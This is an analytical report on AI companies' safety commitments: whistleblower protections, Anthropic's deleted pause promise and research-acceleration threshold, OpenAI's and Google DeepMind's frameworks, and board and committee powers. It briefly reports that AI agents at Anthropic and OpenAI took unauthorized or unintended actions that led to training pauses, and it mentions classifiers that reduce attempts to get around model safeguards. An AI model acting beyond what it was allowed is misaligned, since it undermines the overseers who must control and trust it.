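Anthropic then made this a written policy. It committed not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees, or job candidates, from publicly raising safety concerns. It may still use non-disparagement clauses for other subjects, but they must allow people to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clauses exist.

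Letting people disclose the clause may do as much good as the exception for safety, since it lets employees compare terms and reporters ask about them. The exception clearly covers a complaint that managers ignored a failed test, but it's debatable whether it covers a complaint that the chief executive is dishonest. Anthropic also imposed the policy on itself, so employees have to trust the company to interpret it fairly and not to weaken it later.

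### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53 gives some employees protection that does not depend on a company's goodwill. Since January 2026, it has barred developers of the most capable models from using contracts or policies to stop covered employees from reporting certain dangers, and from retaliating against those who do. Larger developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

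SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. Sayidali and colleagues criticize the high threshold for reporting a danger, which must be one that could lead to a catastrophe. The law also protects reports of violations of SB 53 itself, such as a false statement about safety, so the protection is somewhat broader than that criticism suggests.

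The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people. It would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. It would also stop companies from using agreements like OpenAI's release to force whistleblowers' disputes into private arbitration.

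The bill has made little visible progress. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action since the day Grassley introduced the bill, when it was referred to a Senate committee. It lists only one of the committee's 23 members as a cosponsor. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. The original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

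House members have also proposed a bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, which would include many technology companies. Jan Schakowsky's office announced the bill in October in *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

SB 53 would not have solved Kokotajlo's problem, and Grassley's bill probably would not either. Both are designed mainly for people who report a danger to the government or within their company. Kokotajlo wanted to criticize OpenAI in public, and a company could still try to pay an employee to agree to a non-disparagement clause.

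## Capability thresholds and pause commitments in AI companies' safety policies

OpenAI wrote its equity threat to constrain other people, whereas a company writes a scaling policy to constrain itself. The company also judges whether the rules apply and can change them. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first scaling policy from a major AI company and promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It deleted the promise in February 2026, having never had to pause under it. In November, with the promise no longer in place, it delayed a training run.

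No outsider enforces these commitments, so any effect has to appear in the company's own conduct. The company may prepare before its models reach a capability threshold, and it may do what it promised once they do. It may also rewrite the commitment as the threshold approaches, which is a bad sign if the new version requires less.

### The promise and the third safety level

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of 2023, and level 3 was for more dangerous ones, such as a model that could substantially help people make biological weapons. Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards such models would need.

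Anthropic had to pause training only if a model reached a new level before the safeguards for that level were ready. In a post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) called this a "forcing function" because staff could not launch a model without the safeguards, so those who wanted to launch would also want the safeguards finished.

Anthropic's pause commitment always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose AI development was heading for catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

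Anthropic activated level 3 on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established this. The safeguards included more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal, such as limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's servers. They also included classifiers, smaller AI models that screen users' questions and the main model's answers for help with weapons.

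Anthropic says the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards" and gives the classifiers as its example. The company is judging its own policy, but the cost of the classifiers supports the claim. In tests Anthropic published in January 2025, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent but made the model about 24 percent more expensive to run, a trade-off few customers would have asked for. Still, an AI company has other reasons to avoid helping someone build a biological weapon, and OpenAI introduced similar safeguards under its own policy two months after Anthropic did.

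Anthropic also made level 3's requirements easier to meet shortly before they applied. On March 31, 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. That promise would have required it to publish its level 4 tests by the time it built Opus 4. On May 14, eight days before Opus 4's launch, it narrowed the security requirement. Anthropic previously had to protect the model weights from all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new wording extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

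Anthropic argued that few of its employees were capable of stealing the weights, and that theft was not the most likely route to a biological weapon because many more people could misuse a model by getting around its safeguards. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research objected that a company should not weaken a standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic's argument may be correct, but nothing about it was new in May 2025. If the security team could not have met the old standard by the launch date, the amendment allowed Anthropic to avoid choosing between delaying the model and breaking its commitment.

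### Deleting the promise

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire safety policy. Under the old policy, it had committed to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other companies did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the industry should do, and makes no unconditional promise about the industry-wide measures.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies were inconclusive, and stronger models had appeared by the time the studies ended. It also said that governments had moved slowly on safety and that no company alone could meet the requirements of the highest levels. It cited the think tank RAND, which had judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers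 was "currently not possible".

The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, also makes an argument about competition. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. When Anthropic deleted the promise, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training.

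Critics replied that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and had made the promise anyway. They could also cite *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*, an October 2023 post by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company. He argued that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were a better way to get a pause than a general call for one, because they specified when to stop and what would allow a company to resume. In October 2024, Anthropic itself described its policy as "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Someone who joined Anthropic after reading these statements could reasonably have expected it to stop when the policy required.

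Anthropic's defense is that it always called the policy a "living document". The published versions stated that the board could amend it. The promise therefore bound Anthropic's managers until the board changed it, but did not bind the company itself, a distinction Hubinger's readers may have missed.

The timing also looks awkward, because Anthropic rewrote the policy nineteen days after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported that the model had done so well on most of its automated tests of AI research that the tests could no longer rule out that it had reached a higher capability threshold. The theory of time inconsistency predicts that a company will amend a promise before it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

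Anthropic may not have known how close the capability thresholds were. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026. But Anthropic had data on its unreleased models that Greenblatt could not see.

Anthropic replaced the promise with public safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

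### The July 2026 version

By the summer of 2026, the threshold for automated research mattered most, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring all the other dangers forward at once, including ones nobody has prepared for.

Under the July version, Anthropic can meet this threshold in either of two ways. The first is if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

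Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, which multiplies its "effective" computing power by 9. Two such years multiply it by 81, so the company would need an 81-fold increase in a single year. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough, because research also depends on computing power, which does not double when researchers work faster.

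Anthropic has used the idea of compressing two years of AI progress into one since October 2024, but it has kept changing the rest of the threshold's definition. It first combined a dramatic acceleration with the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher, then separated them in March 2025. It revised the definition again in the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, in April and in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

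The July change settled whether the threshold is met when progress stays steady only because of AI. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on some test, and would now gain 5 without AI's help but 10 with it. AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating.

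That is a sensible answer, but the change also made the threshold harder to meet, one week before Anthropic assessed its models for its August risk report. Anthropic still met the threshold four months later, so it seems more likely that the company had trouble defining the threshold than that it was trying to avoid it.

If Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyze records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish what it finds. It recommends much more for the industry, including security strong enough to stop any malicious insider, even the chief executive. In May 2025, Anthropic exempted itself from defending against insiders with far less power than a chief executive.

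The July version still contains two promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that meets the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

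Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards. Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, each with an independent 70 percent chance of having strong safeguards. The chance that all four have them is 24 percent, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they do. Under the old policy, Anthropic applied level 3 as a precaution because it was uncertain about its own model, but these promises do not require it to delay when it is uncertain about its rivals.

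If every company adopted the second promise, they could all end up with strong safeguards or all with weak ones. If all the safeguards were weak, each company could correctly say that the others' weak safeguards released it from any duty to delay.

California's SB 53 requires companies to follow their published safety frameworks, but it may also not cover these promises, because Anthropic addresses that law mainly in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A court might still treat a false statement about the scaling policy as misleading, but breaking a promise to delay might not violate the law.

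### Meeting the threshold

Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold in a document meant for investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. The company amended it on November 2, in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and again on November 10. Zinner compared the three versions of a paragraph about AI speeding up the company's own research:

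| Filing | Whether Anthropic would notice an acceleration in time | Whether it had met the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | It might notice only afterward | No warning that it might soon do so |
| November 2 | It had already failed to notice one in time | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, though no current model exceeded it |
| November 10 | Same as on November 2 | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

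Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that leaves an important risk out of a prospectus can be liable to investors, so securities law, which is frequently enforced, may have done more than the weaker scaling policy to get the finding disclosed.

Between the two amendments, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of less than 2, but according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it had written in the private version of the same report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from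 the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

METR also assessed the pace in October. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. A score combining many benchmarks gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October.

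Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity and without having seen the redacted material, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 around a threshold of 2, so whether it has been crossed depends heavily on who decides.

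The deletion of the pause commitment may have affected that decision. Suppose a company can't tell whether its factor is 1.9 or 2.1, and meeting the threshold would force a pause costing $2 billion. The company then has a strong financial incentive to settle on 1.9. If meeting the threshold only requires more reports and research projects, the company has little reason to deny that it has met it. Removing the pause commitment may therefore have made Anthropic more honest about its finding, but also reduced the finding's practical consequences.

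The finding had modest consequences. Anthropic's plans for the threshold were already goals in its safety roadmap, and it had finished one of them, a search for ways around its safeguards, in October. The clearest new duty is that if Anthropic heavily redacts a risk report covering a model that meets the threshold, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish its views within 30 days. This duty may not have applied yet, because the finding was about expected progress and Anthropic had just judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. In the November 10 filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

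Anthropic may also tighten its policy. According to the translation of the November 2 filing in IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), the company was considering an amendment to keep humans in control of frontier development. It said it did not intend to let Claude design new frontier models on its own without effective human oversight. A company can strengthen a rule as it nears the rule's trigger, so the direction of a change matters as well as its date.

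### A delay without a pause rule

Twenty days after the finding, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that he wanted the company to use the extra weeks to improve its models' alignment and better protect their weights. The delay could last longer if the company is not satisfied by January, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026) reports that current models stay on sale and smaller research projects continue.

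This was Anthropic's second pause of the year. In July, the company disclosed three incidents in which its AI agents took unauthorized actions. After the incidents, it stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning (a later stage of training) for several weeks and suspended some cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

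Anthropic is not known to have paused training in the 29 months when it had a pause commitment, but it paused or delayed training twice in the nine months after deleting the commitment. The deletion probably did not cause this, since Anthropic's models had become more dangerous and it had more reasons to stop. But the sequence shows that an AI company can slow down without a rule requiring it to.

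In April 2026, Anthropic added to its policy that it might consider pausing even if its promises that depend on competitors did not apply, and the July version says it would "strongly consider" this. Managers can treat this statement as permission to pause, and employees can quote it in an argument, but it does not require Anthropic to pause.

Conviction is the simplest explanation for the delay. In September, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and he now wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The best evidence of sincerity is its staff transfers. Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. That could set the company back by more than six weeks.

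However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. If he read it correctly, the company changed its position within five weeks, so conviction alone does not explain the timing. But lawyers prefer to promise little in a prospectus, and executives may have been more willing to slow down than it suggested.

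The delay does not seem to have cost shareholders much. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought that safer models would sell better, or that six weeks hardly mattered. They may also have been reacting to rumors that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed.

Pressure on Anthropic was growing at the same time. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and days later, on November 19, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters as its shares began trading. Announcing a delay is an obvious response to such pressure, but Anthropic's commitment was much smaller than the ban the protesters wanted on using AI to build more capable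 AI. The company said it would wait 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one.

Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the summer's pauses to an open letter that both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed within hours of its publication. In Anthropic's case, the incidents are a more direct explanation.

Expected legislation best explains the form of the announcement. Amodei presented the company's actions as first steps toward following a law he wanted Congress to pass. He proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days between a much stronger model and its use in building the next, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is a trial of that idea. According to Ortutay, he also called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This closely resembles the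 promise Anthropic deleted in February, but it would bind every developer. The proposal is consistent with the company's claim that it gave up the promise because of its competitors, and also with a wish to have its rivals share the burden of slowing down.

The last explanation is habit. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an official responsible for scaling decisions, staff who wrote risk reports, and years of practice in asking whether safeguards were ready for the next model. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, two of the things the old policy would have required it to check. If habit contributed to the delay, people who had worked under the old policy probably proposed it or made the case for it, and internal documents could show whether they did. Without such documents, habit is hard to distinguish from conviction, since a company that cared about safety would have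 both written the policy and later slowed down.

Large training runs often start late, and AI companies seldom publish their schedules, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Anthropic's six-week delay would have happened anyway.

Pressure and the hope of legislation probably explain why Anthropic made a public announcement in November. They explain the transfer of staff less well, since a company that only wanted good publicity could have moved far fewer people. The old promise probably helped, but the public record can be explained without it.

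The old policy would also have required more than the voluntary delay does. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required security against theft by state-level attackers once AI dramatically accelerated progress. If the company lacked that security in November 2026, the old policy would have called for an open-ended pause. The voluntary delay ends whenever Anthropic is satisfied, and the company has not published a standard that others could use to judge whether it should be satisfied.

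### OpenAI's levels and its charter

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" capability if it could create new ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

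OpenAI first applied the High level in July 2025, to ChatGPT Agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI lacked definite evidence that the system could help a novice make a biological weapon but added the safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic had with Opus 4. In February 2026 it classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity, which led to the dispute with the Midas Project over which safeguards OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI has therefore clearly followed the rule in the first case and arguably in the second.

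Three months before the High level first applied, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse than a plain exception, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met all of them except the public announcement, which others can check.

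Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI would halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. Anthropic gave up a commitment of this kind. OpenAI had not classed any model as Critical when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so its halt rule had not yet been triggered.

OpenAI also set its threshold for AI that improves itself much higher. One test is whether a model amounts to a superhuman research scientist. The other is whether it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. That is a fivefold speedup, while Anthropic's threshold is twofold. The pace that METR estimated for Anthropic in October would be less than half of what OpenAI's rule requires.

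In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also paused some work on its models because of safety concerns. Like Anthropic, it did so after its agents had acted in unintended ways. At both companies, visible failures have so far led to pauses more reliably than forecasts of danger have.

OpenAI made its oldest promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. OpenAI said it would stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to the charter, a typical trigger for the promise might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

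To apply this promise, OpenAI would have to declare that a rival was both ahead of it and careful enough to deserve help. OpenAI's leaders, staff and investors would all lose from this, and they can easily doubt the rival's chances of success or its values. Anthropic's finding in November could have raised the question of whether the promise applied. But a company is unlikely to need to rewrite a promise that takes effect only when it concedes defeat, because it can keep competing instead.

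### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and sets lower alert thresholds to give the company time to prepare. In the first version, the company said it would pause development or deployment, or add other protections, if a model reached an alert threshold before the safeguards were ready. This was weaker than a promise to pause because the company could add protections instead.

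The alerts have led to some preparation. In April 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and said it would test for such abilities more often and speed up work on safeguards. That August, it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with additional protections after the model reached an alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction. An alert is easy to admit because it does not by itself stop anything, which may be why the company has reported several.

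About two months before the cyberattack alert, Google DeepMind had also rewritten its framework, adding that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. All three companies have made some safeguards conditional on what their competitors do. Google DeepMind did so in February 2025, OpenAI two months later, and Anthropic in a limited way in 2024 and much more broadly in 2026.

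Google DeepMind has also tightened its framework. In September 2025, it extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of some advanced models. A model that speeds up AI research could do harm before any customer has access to it, so a rule that applied only at release would come too late.

The table compares the main rules by what each company did before, at and near the trigger:

| Rule | Preparation before the trigger | Behavior at the trigger | Rewriting near the trigger |
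|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's level 3 | Built classifiers and security controls | Applied them while still unsure they were necessary | Narrowed the security requirement eight days earlier |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Probably sped up work on level 3 | Never triggered | Deleted as models approached higher thresholds |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Set public safety goals and met one early | Said it had met the threshold, then delayed training voluntarily | Redefined it in April and July 2026, and considered a stricter rule in November |
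| Anthropic's competitor-dependent delays | Little visible | No known use | None so far |
| OpenAI's High level | Had safeguards ready for ChatGPT Agent | Applied it in 2025, disputed its meaning in 2026 | Added the adjustment clause three months before first use |
| OpenAI's Critical level | No specified safeguards in the 2025 version | Not triggered by February 2026 | Kept the halt in the 2025 rewrite |
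| OpenAI's charter promise | None visible | No known use | Little need, since OpenAI judges its rivals |
| Google DeepMind's capability levels | Tested more often and sped up safeguards after alerts | Added protections at an alert threshold | Made adoption depend partly on rivals two months before an alert |

When Anthropic and OpenAI first had to apply their rules, the required safeguards were ready. The rules may have made the companies prepare, or the companies may have removed requirements they could not meet in time. Anthropic's Level 3 standard includes an example of each. The company built classifiers at considerable cost, and it dropped the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders.

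## Board and trustee powers that are rarely or never used

Anthropic's managers needed board approval to change the company's scaling policy, so the strength of its old promise to pause depended partly on the directors. Directors seldom overrule managers openly, but managers may drop plans they expect the board to reject. To find out whether an unused power matters, researchers have to look at what other people do to avoid its use.

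### Poison pills

Economists have studied this question most closely with the poison pill, a defense against hostile takeovers, which are attempts to buy a company against its board's wishes. The lawyer Martin Lipton devised it in 1982. If anyone buys more than a set percentage of the company, often 15 or 20 percent, without the board's approval, the other shareholders can buy new shares at half price.

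Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $50 each, and a bidder buys 20 million of them, enough to trigger the pill. The other shareholders then buy 80 million new shares at $25. The bidder's stake falls from 20 to 11 percent of the company, and its value falls from $1 billion to about $778 million.

Bidders almost never trigger a poison pill. In December 2008, the software company Trilogy did so deliberately at a smaller rival, Selectica. To protect a tax benefit, Selectica had set its pill to take effect when a shareholder owned just under 5 percent of the company. Its board issued shares to every other shareholder, which cut Trilogy's stake from 6.7 to 3.3 percent. Other bidders negotiate with the board, or ask shareholders to elect new directors who will remove the pill.

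Poison pills seem to affect the price of takeovers more than their number. Hostile bids became less common in the late 1980s as pills spread, but Robert Comment and William Schwert concluded in 1995 that pills explained little of the decline. They also found that shareholders received higher premiums when the target had a pill, which suggests that pills helped boards bargain.

A pill is much stronger when the directors are hard to replace. If a company elects only a third of its board each year, a bidder usually has to win two annual elections before it can remove the pill. Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian studied hostile bids from 1996 to 2000 and reported that an effective staggered board of this kind raised the average target's chance of staying independent from 34 to 61 percent and reduced its shareholders' returns by 8 to 10 percent.

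Other studies have found little effect. In 2017, Matthew Cain, Stephen McKeon and Steven Davidoff Solomon reported that state laws endorsing poison pills had no discernible impact on hostile bids. Emiliano Catan found in 2019 that adopting a pill when no bid was expected did not noticeably change a company's value.

Coates had already offered an explanation for such results. A board can adopt a pill overnight, so a company without one is almost as well protected as a company with one. Researchers comparing the two groups would find no difference, even if the power to adopt a pill deterred many bidders, because both groups have that power. Twitter's board adopted a pill in April 2022, the day after Elon Musk offered to buy the company, and accepted his offer ten days later at the original price.

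### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The nonprofit controlled the company, and the directors chose their own successors. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft had no seat on the board despite having committed about $13 billion.

One of the four, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, later testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had been waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. The power to fire the chief executive had therefore been dormant partly because nobody could assemble a majority.

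Within three days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed their letter too. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Employees also stood to lose money if Altman didn't return, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back as chief executive five days after the board fired him. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

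Nobody had legally overruled the directors. They could dismiss a chief executive, but they could not make employees work for a new one or make Microsoft support the company without Altman. The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had made it easy for them to leave. Mass resignations would have left the nonprofit in control of a company with few researchers and perhaps little money.

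The board failed partly because it was poorly prepared. It gave the public a vague reason, told Microsoft only minutes before the announcement, and appointed an interim chief executive who soon sided with Altman. Directors with documented reasons and a willing successor might have prevailed, so this case does not show that a board can never remove a popular founder.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call people like OpenAI's directors "guardians" because they appoint themselves, answer to nobody, and can sacrifice investors' profits for a mission. They argue that guardians can do too much, harming both investors and their own mission. In their view, this happened at OpenAI, where the firing nearly destroyed the company and the most safety-minded researchers eventually left, some to start potential competitors. The more common criticism is that guardians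 will give in to commercial pressure, and a 2025 Harvard Law Review article, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, describes employees paid in equity as one source of it.

Their other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let a board of independent directors override it to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their conflicts privately for about two decades. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's agreement. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight that followed, and in 2022 it let the licensee sell the ice cream in Israel permanently.

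Both cases suggest that such a power works best before anyone uses it openly. But Fried and Reiter's evidence is lopsided, because quiet concessions are harder to see than public disasters. Unilever may have quietly given way many times in those two decades. At OpenAI, many of the safety researchers left months after the crisis and had other complaints, so the firing is only one possible cause of their departure.

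Altman also made concessions, agreeing to an outside investigation and staying off the board until March 2024. That month, the investigators concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal. The crisis probably weakened any later threat to fire him because it showed how many employees would follow him.

### The clause on artificial general intelligence

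OpenAI's board also never used its power to decide that the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), as OpenAI's charter defines it. Under the partnership that began in 2019, Microsoft's license covered only technology short of AGI, so no single investor could control AGI itself.

The companies later added a financial test. The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. According to Wired, declaring AGI under this test required Microsoft's agreement, but the board could still declare AGI on its own under the charter's definition and withhold the new technology.

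Microsoft had reason to worry about even a small chance that OpenAI's board would end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's future technology. If Microsoft valued those rights at $100 billion and saw a 10 percent chance of the board ending them, removing the clause would be worth up to $10 billion to a risk-neutral Microsoft. OpenAI could not count on getting that much, because Microsoft could have contested a premature declaration in court. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly in February 2025 that declaring one's own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

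The clause became a central issue in 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure and Microsoft wanted to keep its access after AGI. Wired reported that OpenAI had not published a paper grading AI systems on five levels of generality, and that some people involved thought the paper could make it harder to declare AGI later. OpenAI denied holding the paper back to protect its relationship with Microsoft.

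In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the clause with terms that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the panel confirmed AGI. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

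OpenAI and Microsoft revised their deal again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments, subject to a total cap, now run through 2030 regardless of what its technology achieves. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Declaring AGI would therefore no longer end the payments or Microsoft's access to the models.

This clause is the clearest case in AI of a never-triggered rule that affected behavior, because Microsoft bargained to get rid of it. Outsiders can't tell how much the clause was worth, since the companies traded many other things in the same negotiation. By then it had little to do with safety. It affected how the two companies divided money and technology, and there is no sign that it made either of them build AI more cautiously.

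### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. That September, OpenAI removed him and made the group an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee could delay a model's release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, made this power harder to remove. In October 2025 they set conditions for not opposing the restructuring that turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit with a public purpose. Under those conditions, the committee stays with the nonprofit, which appoints the company's directors. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.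 Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but only observes the company's board. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Under these terms, the committee could have demanded more safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex even if OpenAI's framework did not require them. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about whether the framework did. It is not publicly known whether the committee considered using this power.

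The committee is not publicly known to have used its power to halt a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but he declined to say whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential.

The committee may have influenced one delay. In July 2025, Altman postponed the release of an open-weight model, saying that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests, and OpenAI released it in August. Altman did not mention the committee. Kolter may have asked for the delay, managers may have expected him to object, or they may have decided to wait regardless of him.

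The conditions may not last. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Changing these terms would be harder than changing a scaling policy, because OpenAI would have to persuade officials who answer to voters.

### Anthropic's trust and its slow start

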